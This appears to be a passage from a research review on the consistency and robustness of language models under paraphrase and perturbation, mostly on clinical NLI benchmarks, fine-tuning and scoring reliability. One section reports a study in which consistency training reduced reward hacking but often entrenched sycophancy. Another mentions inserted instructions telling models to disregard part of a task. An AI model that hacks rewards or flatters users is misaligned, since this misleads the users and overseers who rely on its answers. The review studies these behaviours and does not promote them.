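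Golsefid summarises the results with a score called stability. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model answers test i correctly and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢ be the share of the text that changed, measured by comparing characters. Then:

Stability = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Despite its name, this is accuracy with more weight on heavily altered problems, not a form of consistency. The table compares stability with ordinary accuracy on the unchanged problems. (For unanswerable questions, a language model graded how clearly each response recognised the problem, with partial credit.)

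| Type of test | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged problems | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrases | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Padding | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Irrelevant text was a serious problem only for GPT-4o-mini. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on unchanged problems. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of padding, but the other three models did not collapse with either. All four collapsed when the added text gave instructions that conflicted with the task, such as an order to disregard part of it. All four also collapsed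 on unanswerable questions, and the three larger models recognised an impossible premise only 7% to 8% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini did much worse than Phi-4-mini, which is odd because Phi-4-mini is weaker on the unchanged problems. The scoring may have contributed. When a response has no clearly marked answer, the program takes the last number in it, so it could pick up an irrelevant quantity mentioned at the end. Padding probably didn't help Phi-4-mini, even though it scored higher with padding than without. The automatic checks may have let through more versions of the easier problems than of the harder ones.

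Results on harder problems are less reassuring. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 unpublished problems in graduate microeconomics, each with one correct answer, and added to each a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The passages have a median length of 37 words, compared with 226 for the problems. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times.

The irrelevant passage lowered average accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% on the original problems. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by up to 27 points, and rose by 0.2 points for the other, Claude Sonnet 4. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that cannot reason. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not detectably reduce the drop caused by the passage.

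The models' answers were still about as stable across the five repeats with the passage as without it. When the prompt did not ask for an explanation, Akimitsu's measure of stability was 0.867 with the passage and 0.860 without. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models changed their answers more. Comparing the two versions of the prompt therefore reveals a problem that repeating one version would not, because a 12-point drop in accuracy means that at least 12% of the answers went from right to wrong.

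Familiarity with the problems may partly explain the difference between these results and o4-mini's near-perfect scores. Golsefid's 100 problems have been public for years, and a model trained on a problem, or on many like it, may already have learned which numbers matter. Akimitsu's problems were new to the models, so they had to identify the relevant information themselves. Difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation, because the passage harmed performance most on problems that the models had rated as easy.

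## What does fine-tuning do to faithfulness and consistency?

Fine-tuning on fewer than 2,000 clinical examples can turn a small model that accepts almost every statement into one that usually distinguishes true statements from false. It is much less clear whether fine-tuning also makes the model's answers more stable. The best evidence comes from studies that test the same model with and without fine-tuning.

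### The same model before and after

Gema and colleagues prompted several open models, then fine-tuned them on the NLI4CT training set with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model spends most of its computation multiplying inputs by large matrices of learned numbers. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Gema and colleagues used a rank of 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. A and B together would contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W, and training changes only these. The matrices added across the whole model are together called an adapter.

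| Model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency | True accepted | False accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 87% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 63% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 89% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 45% | 28% |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 56% | 55% |
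| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 48% | 23% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 50% | 5% |

Like the organisers' other uncorrected scores, the consistency figures are accuracies, and the faithfulness figures very probably are too. A faithfulness of 0.13 therefore means that Mistral accepted 87% of the altered statements, all of which are false. The "true accepted" column is an estimate based on each model's accuracy on the label-preserving items, assuming that the model accepts the false statements among them as often as it accepts the altered ones. The estimate could easily be off by several points.

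The prompted open models accepted false statements about as often as true ones, so they could barely tell them apart. After fine-tuning, Mistral accepted 63% of the true statements and 23% of the false ones. A greater tendency to answer "contradiction" cannot explain this gap, because it would have lowered both figures by similar amounts.

Better prompts helped much less. The prompt with the best average score for Mistral combined two worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. With this prompt, the model accepted 50% of true statements and 39% of false ones, by the same estimate.

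Gema and colleagues write that fine-tuning improved every metric for every model, but the F1 of Llama 2 7B fell from 0.64 to 0.61. That drop is misleading because a model can score well on this F1 by accepting everything. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the original statements probably rose from about 50% to 64%. Fine-tuning failed outright with Meditron-7B, which then answered "contradiction" to almost everything.

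The size of the improvement depends heavily on the prompt given to the untrained model. *Lisbon Computational Linguists at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) also describes a system based on Mistral 7B, but reports a faithfulness of 0.61 before any training and 0.83 for the final system. In the Edinburgh results, the untrained model nearly always answered "entailment" to the prompt used, which may explain much of the jump from 0.13 to 0.77.

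### Merging two adapters

Gema and colleagues also tried to improve consistency by training a second adapter with a different objective, called a triplet loss. Each training example consists of a trial report, a true statement about it and a false one. The model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the loss compares the distances between these lists:

Loss = max(0, d(report, true) − d(report, false) + 1)

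The loss is zero only if the false statement is at least one unit farther from the report than the true statement is. For example, if the true statement is at distance 3 and the false one is at distance 5, the loss is zero. If the false one is at distance 3.5 instead, the loss is 0.5, and training moves the true statement closer to the report and the false one farther away. Gema and colleagues hoped this would teach the model to separate sentences that look alike but differ in meaning.

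They averaged this adapter with an ordinary one trained to output the correct label. The base model was MistralLite, a variant of Mistral 7B.

| Adapter | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7478 | 0.8727 | 0.7220 |
| Average of the two | 0.7824 | 0.8391 | 0.7372 |

The abstract overstates the gain in consistency by a factor of ten, reporting 0.152 instead of the table's 0.0152. The true gain is about 63 more correct answers on the 4,136 label-preserving items. But the merged model rejected 29 fewer of the altered statements, so the net gain is 34 correct answers out of 5,000.

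The merged model accepted more true statements (about 57% instead of 48%) and more false ones (about 16% instead of 13%). Gema and colleagues interpret the results as better recognition of similar meanings and worse recognition of changed ones, but a simpler explanation is that the model became more likely to accept any statement. Averaging also weakens the ordinary adapter, which could have this effect even without the triplet loss. Testing the ordinary adapter at reduced strength would have helped to settle the question.

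### Fine-tuning or a few examples?

Newer models need less training to do well on the original statements. *Impact de l’affinage de modèles génératifs pour l’inférence en langue naturelle* (Kebdi, Longuépée et al., 2026) compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting on the 500 original test statements, running every setting three times. The table gives the average accuracy of each method's best setting.

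| Model | No examples | Two examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5% | 71.3% | 76.1% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 73.9% | 77.3% | 79.2% |

The differences between using two examples and fine-tuning were not statistically significant for either model. With 500 statements, a real difference of a few points could easily go undetected.

Fine-tuned and few-shot Phi-4 had similar accuracy but often made errors on different statements. After a majority vote over the three runs, the fine-tuned version was right on 56 statements that the few-shot version got wrong, and wrong on 43 that it got right. Kebdi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning harmed Phi-4's handling of multiple exclusion criteria. Their evidence is that the eligibility items that only the few-shot version got right contained 5.5 negations on average, but there were only 11 such items.

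The fine-tuned models also varied more between runs. Phi-4 gave the same answer in all three runs for 90% of statements with two examples, but for 82% after fine-tuning. Retraining a model with a different random seed can evidently change many of its predictions even when the input stays the same. This is a reason to be cautious about small differences between single training runs, such as the effect of merging adapters.

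Kebdi and colleagues also used NLI4PR, a data set for testing whether a model can judge a patient's eligibility for a trial. It describes each patient once in medical terms and once in everyday language. With a simple prompt, Qwen's F1 was 6.9 points higher on the medical versions, and fine-tuning reduced the gap to 0.5 points. This is encouraging, but the training data contained both kinds of language. Nearly equal F1 scores also don't show that the model gave the same answer to both descriptions of each patient.

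In smaller models, some of the improvement from fine-tuning comes from learning to answer in the right format. Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini. Average F1 on NLI4CT rose by 8 to 12 points with each of the four prompts that asked for reasoning. Before training, one model produced a valid label only 70.6% of the time with one of these prompts. After training, every model produced a valid label more than 97% of the time.

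Fine-tuning on labels alone lowered average F1 by about two points in that study, although it clearly helped the models that Kebdi and colleagues tested. Jullien and colleagues attribute the loss to the absence of intermediate reasoning in the training data. Their models were also smaller than those of Kebdi and colleagues, and each was trained on 500 examples rather than 1,700. Some of the reasoning-trained models' improvement carried over to other tasks. On two other clinical data sets, F1 improved in 24 of 32 combinations of model, prompt and data set.

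Neither study measured faithfulness or consistency on NLI4CT-P, so their results show how fine-tuning affects accuracy but not whether the models keep or change their answers when they should.

### Pretraining and paraphrases

Srikanth and colleagues measured consistency more directly, using human-written paraphrases of problems in which a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion. They conclude that consistency rises dramatically with pretraining but not with fine-tuning.

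The pretraining test compared five RoBERTa models pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens of general text, all fine-tuned on the same examples. Accuracy and consistency both rose with each increase in pretraining data. Consistency rose fastest up to 100 million tokens. Beyond that, the share of the variance in correctness due to wording stayed about the same, so the later gains in consistency were roughly what higher accuracy alone would bring.

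The fine-tuning test used one fully pretrained RoBERTa-large, trained on 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the available examples. With 5% or less, the model gave every problem the same label, so it was highly consistent but only about 50% accurate. As the amount of data grew, accuracy rose and consistency fell. The paper plots the curves without printing the values, but it gives scores for RoBERTa models trained on the full data.

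| Source of the problems | Training examples | Accuracy on paraphrases | Paraphrastic consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75,200 | 84.6% | 90.1% |
| ATOMIC (everyday events) | 28,300 | 77.9% | 87.1% |
| Social norms | 65,300 | 87.8% | 91.9% |

A model that makes the same prediction for every problem is perfectly consistent, so its consistency can only fall once it starts to distinguish between problems. The fall therefore does not mean that fine-tuning damaged the model. The pretraining curve rises partly because all the models on it had already been fully fine-tuned, so they were past this stage.

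This also reconciles the finding with the Edinburgh results, where the figures reported as Mistral's consistency, which rose from 0.42 to 0.71 with fine-tuning, are actually accuracies. A model that accepts 87% of statements at random gives two versions of a statement the same label 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), so the prompted model's real consistency was probably at least that high. The average corrected consistency in the shared task was 0.78. Fine-tuning may therefore have raised Mistral's accuracy considerably without making its answers any more consistent.

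There is some evidence that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also makes it more sensitive to wording. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) measures how much paraphrasing changes the probabilities that models give to each answer, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities don't change. The divergence was below 0.15 for some models that had only been pretrained and above 1.0 for the instruction-tuned Dolly models. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the answers will also have a low divergence, because it doesn't favor any answer. Qwen-7B, which was not instruction-tuned, had a divergence above 0.5, yet its probabilities before and after paraphrasing were the most strongly correlated.

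### Training a model to reason first

Liu and Thoma trained the label-only version of their Mixtral system on labels alone, and the reasoning version on reasoning written by GPT-4. For the reasoning version, they kept only the 1,413 of 1,700 training examples that GPT-4 had labeled correctly.

With a single chain of reasoning, F1 was the same as for the label-only version (0.787), but accuracy was higher on the altered statements (0.90, up from 0.81) and slightly lower on the label-preserving items. The table gives these rates, and some of the rates for individual types of change, as numbers of correct answers.

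| Type of item | Label only | One chain | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rephrasing, original true (750) | 603 | 670 | 674 |
| Contradiction rephrasing, original false (750) | 571 | 632 | 633 |
| Paraphrase (1,500) | 1,171 | 1,167 | 1,203 |
| All altered statements (864) | 700 | 775 | 781 |
| All label-preserving items (4,136) | 3,046 | 2,985 | 3,016 |

Liu and Thoma conclude that reasoning is critical for faithful answers, but reasoning helped about as much on contradiction rephrasings of false statements, where the correct label stays the same, as on those of true statements. It therefore made the model either better at rejecting false statements in general or just more likely to reject any statement. The paraphrase results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. If the model rejected false paraphrases as often as it rejected the rephrasings in the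 second row, the share of true paraphrases it accepted fell from about 80% to 71%. Over all 5,000 perturbed statements, the version with one chain was right on only 14 more than the label-only version.

The model may have picked up this caution from GPT-4, which rejected nearly all false statements in the Edinburgh tests but also about half of the true ones. Since the two versions of Mixtral learned from different data, the comparison can't separate the effect of writing out the reasoning from the effect of imitating GPT-4.

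Majority voting added 1.3 points to F1, 0.7 to accuracy on altered statements and 0.75 to accuracy on label-preserving items. If eleven chains each had a 75% chance of being right and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. Accuracy over all the perturbed statements was 76%, so the chains must have repeated each other's mistakes. Liu and Thoma note that they sampled only about ten chains per statement, compared with 40 in the paper that introduced the method. More chains would not help much with shared errors, because a vote can correct a mistake only if most of the chains avoid it.

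### Training on altered statements

An obvious remedy is to include perturbed statements in the training data. Wang and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases and contradictions of the true training statements. They then replaced an important word in each true statement with a related medical term. Finally, they had GPT-3.5 turn statements into multiple-choice questions about numbers, which the model being trained learned to answer as a second task.

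For the large version of DeBERTa, faithfulness rose from 67.1% to 80.0% and consistency from 71.1% to 74.5%, while F1 fell from 77.3% to 74.1%. Most of these gains came from the first step. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a small trade-off between robustness and performance on the original statements, and suggest that F1 may have dropped because some generated examples were faulty.

Their own figures show something different. The columns for precision and recall appear to be swapped. There are 250 true originals, so recall must be a multiple of 0.4%, and only the figures labelled "precision" fit. With the columns the right way round, one can work out how many originals each model accepted:

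| Model | True originals accepted | False originals rejected | Altered statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large DeBERTa, original data | 202 (81%) | 179 (72%) | 67% |
| Large DeBERTa, all additions | 173 (69%) | 206 (82%) | 80% |
| Base DeBERTa, original data | 151 (60%) | 168 (67%) | 58% |
| Base DeBERTa, all additions | 148 (59%) | 171 (68%) | 62% |

The large model got almost as many originals right after the additions (379) as before (381). Its F1 fell because it answered "contradiction" more often, which also explains most of the gain in faithfulness. Its rejection rate rose by 13 percentage points for altered statements, but also by 11 points for unaltered false statements. The additions may have brought a further gain of about two points, and about three for the smaller base model, which are modest improvements for a method designed to teach this skill.

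The Lisbon team also trained on its own paraphrases and negations, but not on statements with appended text. This training brought no obvious benefit for statements with appended definitions. The system got 40.6% of them wrong, and Liu and Thoma's system, which had no perturbed training data, got 43% wrong. The Lisbon system did better on the other label-preserving items, where its published consistency of 0.72 implies an error rate of about 21%. This gap might mean that the model had learned the particular changes in its training data without becoming more robust in general, but Liu and Thoma's similar result and the debatable labels of the definition items make that uncertain.

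A better experiment would be to train the same model several times, leaving out a different type of change each time, and compare its scores on the omitted type with those of a model trained on all types. No one seems to have done this with NLI4CT-P.

### Training for agreement

Consistency training doesn't need correct labels. It gives a model several versions of an input and penalises it for answering them differently. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as:

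Loss = average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the input x, f is the model's output or internal state, and d measures the difference. A constant predictor would have zero loss, so any practical method needs something else to keep the model useful.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, train a model on its own majority answer. If the model answers "entailment" to nine of 15 versions of a question, their method treats "entailment" as correct and trains the model to give it for all 15. It also moves the model's probabilities on versions where it is less confident towards those on versions where it is most confident. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the question. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) instead fine-tunes two smaller Llama models on answers from GPT-4, the most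 consistent of the models it compares.

Hejabi and colleagues tested their method on 11 data sets, five of them for NLI. They varied the wording of the prompt template and kept the premise and statement the same. Agreement is the chance that the model gives the same label with two different templates. The table gives the NLI results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Data set | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
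|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 52% | 79% | 39% | 58% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53% | 68% | 32% | 40% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 53% | 69% | 31% | 36% |
| CommitmentBank | 47% | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| RTE | 85% | 93% | 78% | 82% |

Training for agreement clearly worked on the first round of ANLI, where F1 rose by 19 points even though the model was not given the correct labels. On the third round, agreement rose by 16 points but F1 rose by only 5, to about the level of guessing among three labels, so the model's answers must often have been consistent but wrong. The method depends on the majority label being right. Most of the benefit came from training on the majority label. Across all 11 data sets, this alone raised agreement by 11.7 points, compared with 11.6 for the full method, although the full method did slightly better on F1.

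The improvement also extended to templates that the model had not seen. Hejabi and colleagues trained on five or ten templates and tested on five others, using RTE and the three rounds of ANLI. They report better performance and higher agreement on the new templates, though results on the third ANLI round dipped slightly when they went from five training templates to ten. Those results recovered with 15 templates, but these included the five test templates. When they trained on one data set and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 pairs, by 7.5 points on average.

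New templates are still the same type of change as the old ones. Hejabi and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Yan and colleagues that comes closer to testing new types of change. Yan and colleagues trained a model on paraphrased instructions, then tested it on instructions with typos, substituted words or random text at the end, and on instructions paraphrased in other languages. Average accuracy was 2.5% higher than after ordinary training on instructions. This suggests that some robustness carries over to new types of change, but not much.

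None of these tests included changes that alter the correct label. A model that has learned to ignore small differences in wording might also ignore a changed dose, and measuring agreement between equivalent prompts would not detect this failure.

### What agreement cannot correct

Consistency training can remove only errors that vary between versions of an input. If a model relies on word overlap, for example, it will give the same wrong answer to two paraphrases that share the same words with the premise, so the consistency loss will be zero.

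Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea on models they trained to have one of four faults. The most relevant fault was reliance on a misleading cue. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have certain ratings, and the test data reversed the pattern. Across 173 runs, five methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers reduced this fault about half the time, as one would expect if they had no effect.

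The same methods more often reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But they usually increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and reduced it in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many forms and so varies between answers, while agreeing with the user is a stable behavior that consistency training reinforces.

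In the control experiment, however, retraining models on one of their own answers per question, without selecting for consistency, reduced reward hacking about as reliably as consistency training did, so the improvement may have had little to do with agreement. Sycophancy did not increase in the control. With consistency training, the increase depended on the model. Among the Llama 3.1 models compared, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base versions but barely changed in the instruction-tuned ones.

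## How far can a measured score be trusted?

A few points' difference in faithfulness or consistency can come from faulty test items, from chance or from the way researchers score the answers.

### Do the perturbed versions mean what they should?

If a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, a model that correctly changes its answer will get a lower consistency score. Researchers guard against this by having people review the paraphrases, by requiring that the two versions entail each other, or by using a second model to check that they mean the same thing.

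Srikanth and colleagues had people validate every paraphrase in their collection. In one problem, two men carrying skateboards are adjusting their wheels as they walk. "Changing the settings on their wheels" was an acceptable paraphrase, but re-waxing the boards was not. Human reviewers still miss errors. Those for NLI4CT-P accepted a change from nine months to 36 weeks, which is about three weeks too short.

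The entailment rule catches rewrites that add or drop information, but it is only as reliable as the NLI model that applies it. Faghih and colleagues used BART-large fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Arakelyan and colleagues tested a model of the same description and found that at least one paraphrase changed the model's predicted label on 12% of MultiNLI items.

The table compares how well these checks did.

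| Study | Check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Arakelyan and colleagues | The tested model must predict entailment both ways | People accepted 99% of 100 pairs |
| Faghih and colleagues, July | GPT-4.1-mini as judge, plus entailment both ways | People agreed on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs |
| Faghih and colleagues, October | GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, plus entailment both ways | People agreed on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs |

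Arakelyan and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 between their two annotators. That is inconsistent with the annotators accepting 99 of 100 pairs, since kappa would then be 1 if both rejected the remaining pair and 0 if only one did. The October study by Faghih and colleagues reports the same number of pairs and the same agreement as the July study for two of its three data sets, despite the different judges, so it may have reused the earlier annotations. Its figures also compare one person's verdict with the filter's, so they don't show how often two people would agree.

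Even a low fault rate matters when a score depends on the worst of several paraphrases. If 1% of paraphrases are faulty, about 5% of items with five paraphrases will have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faults could therefore account for a noticeable part of the 12.9% relaxed fooling rate on MultiNLI. On GSM8K in the October study, people disagreed with the filter on 2.3% of pairs. If all of those were faulty paraphrases, 13% of questions with six paraphrases would include one. For comparison, the median model was brittle on about 20% of questions. The 13% is an upper estimate of the questions affected, because some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes and many faulty paraphrases won't change the answer. Faulty paraphrases have much less effect on scores that average over paraphrases.

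*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 automatic text changes, includes a useful test of the judge. Llama 3.3 70B compared 313 pairs of texts and rated 67% of the changes meant to be harmless as equivalent, against only 15% of the control changes, which deliberately altered the content. The test also exposed two bugs in the software. Tran also measured how many characters each change affected, since a judge can rate a pair as equivalent just because the text barely changed.

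The judge was far from perfect, though. It accepted a rewrite that changed a question beginning "What is the capital of France" into one beginning "Why did the capital of France". Tran also discounts many of the low scores, arguing, for example, that adding an emotional introduction naturally makes a message read as a different one. That is plausible, but it means someone still has to decide when to overrule the judge.

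All these checks are for paraphrases. After a label-altering change, the new statement must both differ from the original and be false according to the trial report. Someone has to compare it with the report, which takes much longer than comparing two sentences.

### When the tested model chooses its own test

Arakelyan and colleagues used each tested model to apply the entailment rule to its own test items. This is a fair way to detect contradictions between a model's predictions, but it gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary rewording changes a prediction, because the model's own output determines which rewordings are included.

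Suppose a statement has ten correct paraphrases. The model fails to recognise four of them as equivalent and changes its label on three of those four. The filter removes all four, so the measured rate of change is zero, although the true rate is three in ten. A model that recognised all ten would face a harder test because the filter would remove none. The filter can also make a model's score too low. If the model wrongly accepts a rewrite as equivalent when its meaning has changed, but correctly changes its label, the test counts the correct answer as a failure.

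The solution is to have people or models outside the comparison prepare one set of paraphrases in advance. The July study by Faghih and colleagues gave every model the same paraphrases, but GPT-4.1-mini, one of the tested models, wrote and judged them and helped to grade the answers to the factual questions. It had the lowest mismatch rate on both sets of mathematics problems. It still had the lowest rate on GSM8K when GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, so lenient judging probably doesn't explain its lead. But it may have benefited from reading questions in its own style.

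### How precise is a score?

The majority-vote system of Liu and Thoma correctly rejected 107 of the 114 numerical contradictions whose originals were true, a score of 0.939. If the items were independent, the standard error would be:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.939 × 0.061/114) ≈ 0.022

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.89 to 0.98. The Wilson interval, which works better for scores close to 1, runs from 0.88 to 0.97.

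The label-only version of the system got 97 of the same items right. Whether the ten-item difference could be luck depends on how many items each version got right that the other got wrong. If voting corrected ten mistakes and introduced none, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.002. If it corrected all 17 of the label-only version's mistakes but made seven new ones, the p-value is 0.064, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both cases give the same totals, so the item-by-item predictions are needed to tell them apart.

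The items are not really independent either. No original has more than three numerical contradictions, so the 114 items come from at least 38 originals. A model that misreads a trial report is likely to fail on every version of a statement about it. With m versions per original, the effective sample size is roughly:

Effective n = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results on two versions of the same original. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model always succeeds on both versions or fails on both.

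The variance figures from Srikanth and colleagues suggest a realistic value for ρ, the share of the variance that is not due to wording. For RoBERTa on their SNLI-based problems, ρ was about 0.62. With that value and three versions per original, 114 items give only about as much information as 51 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.034.

The same problem affects the main NLI4CT-P scores. The table gives approximate standard errors for the two extremes, using typical scores from the shared task.

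| Score | Items | Originals | Standard error if ρ = 0 | Standard error if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical contradictions, 0.939 | 114 | At least 38 | 0.022 | Up to 0.039 |
| Faithfulness, 0.90 | 864 | 250 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Consistency, 0.78 | 4,136 | 500 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

The uncertainty could be three times what one would expect from a sample of 4,136 pairs, so I would not read much into a gap of one or two points between systems on either score.

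There is no need to estimate ρ in practice, because one can resample by original:

1. Draw 500 originals at random from the 500 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each original drawn, include all its perturbed versions.
3. Recalculate the score, including the number of pairs that qualify for faithfulness.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

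To compare two models, one can score both on the same draw and record the difference each time. For NLI4CT-P, drawing trial reports would be safer still, because the experts wrote true and false statements in pairs about the same section.

In their October study, Faghih and colleagues resampled by question in this way. They found 40 pairs of models with similar accuracy in which the more accurate model less often got every phrasing of a question right. The difference was statistically significant in only 16 of those pairs.

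### Asking the same question twice

A model that gives different answers to two paraphrases might also do so when given the same sentence twice. Suppose it answers "entailment" 90% of the time and "not entailment" 10% of the time, however the statement is phrased. Two answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so its consistency will be 0.82 even though the wording has no effect. To measure the effect of wording, researchers need to know how often answers differ when the input stays the same.

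*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests running an evaluation about ten times or more on fixed inputs to establish how much the results vary when the input stays the same. Without this baseline, results can be hard to interpret. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured a model's confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. Confidence differed by 0.163 on average between two phrasings of the same fact, which they attribute to sampling separately for each phrasing. If the model gave its main answer half the time, sampling alone would produce an average difference of about 0.14, and less if the model were more confident. The wording therefore probably had some effect too, but measuring how much would require comparing two sets of samples from the same phrasing.

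Many researchers try to avoid the problem by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. In theory, the same input then always gives the same output.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes running a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

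The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. Occasionally the difference changes which token is most probable, and the texts diverge from that token on.

The company rewrote the relevant calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 outputs were then identical. This made a test on a smaller model about 60% slower. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for a similar feature in SGLang, a program for running language models. Such a feature only helps people who run the model themselves or whose provider offers it. *M-GATE*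 (2026) notes that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

How much this matters for a consistency score depends on how often the label changes, not just the text. The evidence varies:

- *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that repeated outputs at temperature zero differed in wording 1% to 7% of the time, but in meaning less than 1% of the time.
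- *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of models using software tools, found identical output in only 100 of 180 pairs. Yet when the researchers repeated a set of 80 tasks, every one came out exactly the same, so the differences may depend on a prompt's position in the run.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cites a study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% under supposedly deterministic settings.

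The October study by Faghih and colleagues has the most relevant figures because it compares variation between repeated runs with variation between wordings. At temperature zero, repeated answers to the same wording differed in correctness 0.2% to 4.9% of the time, while answers to different wordings differed up to 16.4% of the time. In a full rerun of GSM8K with four model set-ups, only 1.2% to 2.3% of individual answers changed between right and wrong, but these changes affected 5.5% to 11.6% of questions. Measures based on whether a model fails any version of a question therefore also include a good deal of noise.

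### When the scoring creates the difference

A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong if it wasn't written to handle the answer's format. If one prompt leads the model to write "B" and another leads it to write out the option in full, accuracy may appear to fall sharply even though the answer is the same.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the scoring method explains much of the sensitivity to prompts found in earlier research. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual automatic scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper gives the new range as 0.17, which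 is impossible with such a small deviation. It may be a misprint for 0.017.) The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across prompts, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

A language model isn't always needed to judge answers. On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. Judges can also add variation. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy was 0.020 when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

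These results concern overall accuracy, but the study's human grading shows that individual answers were less stable. People graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. Correctness was the same under every prompt for 73% of questions overall, and for 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More than a quarter of questions therefore had at least one right and one wrong answer, though Hua and colleagues take the result as evidence that prompts have minimal impact. Some of the changes in correctness may be run-to-run variation, which they did not measure.

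The 2026 studies are consistent with this. In July, Faghih and colleagues used four models to grade factual answers and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed, including both stronger models. For mathematics, they treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Even with this scoring, GPT-4.1's mismatch rates ranged from 3% to 14%. Rigid matching therefore seems to explain many of the large swings in benchmark scores, but not all the changes in individual answers.

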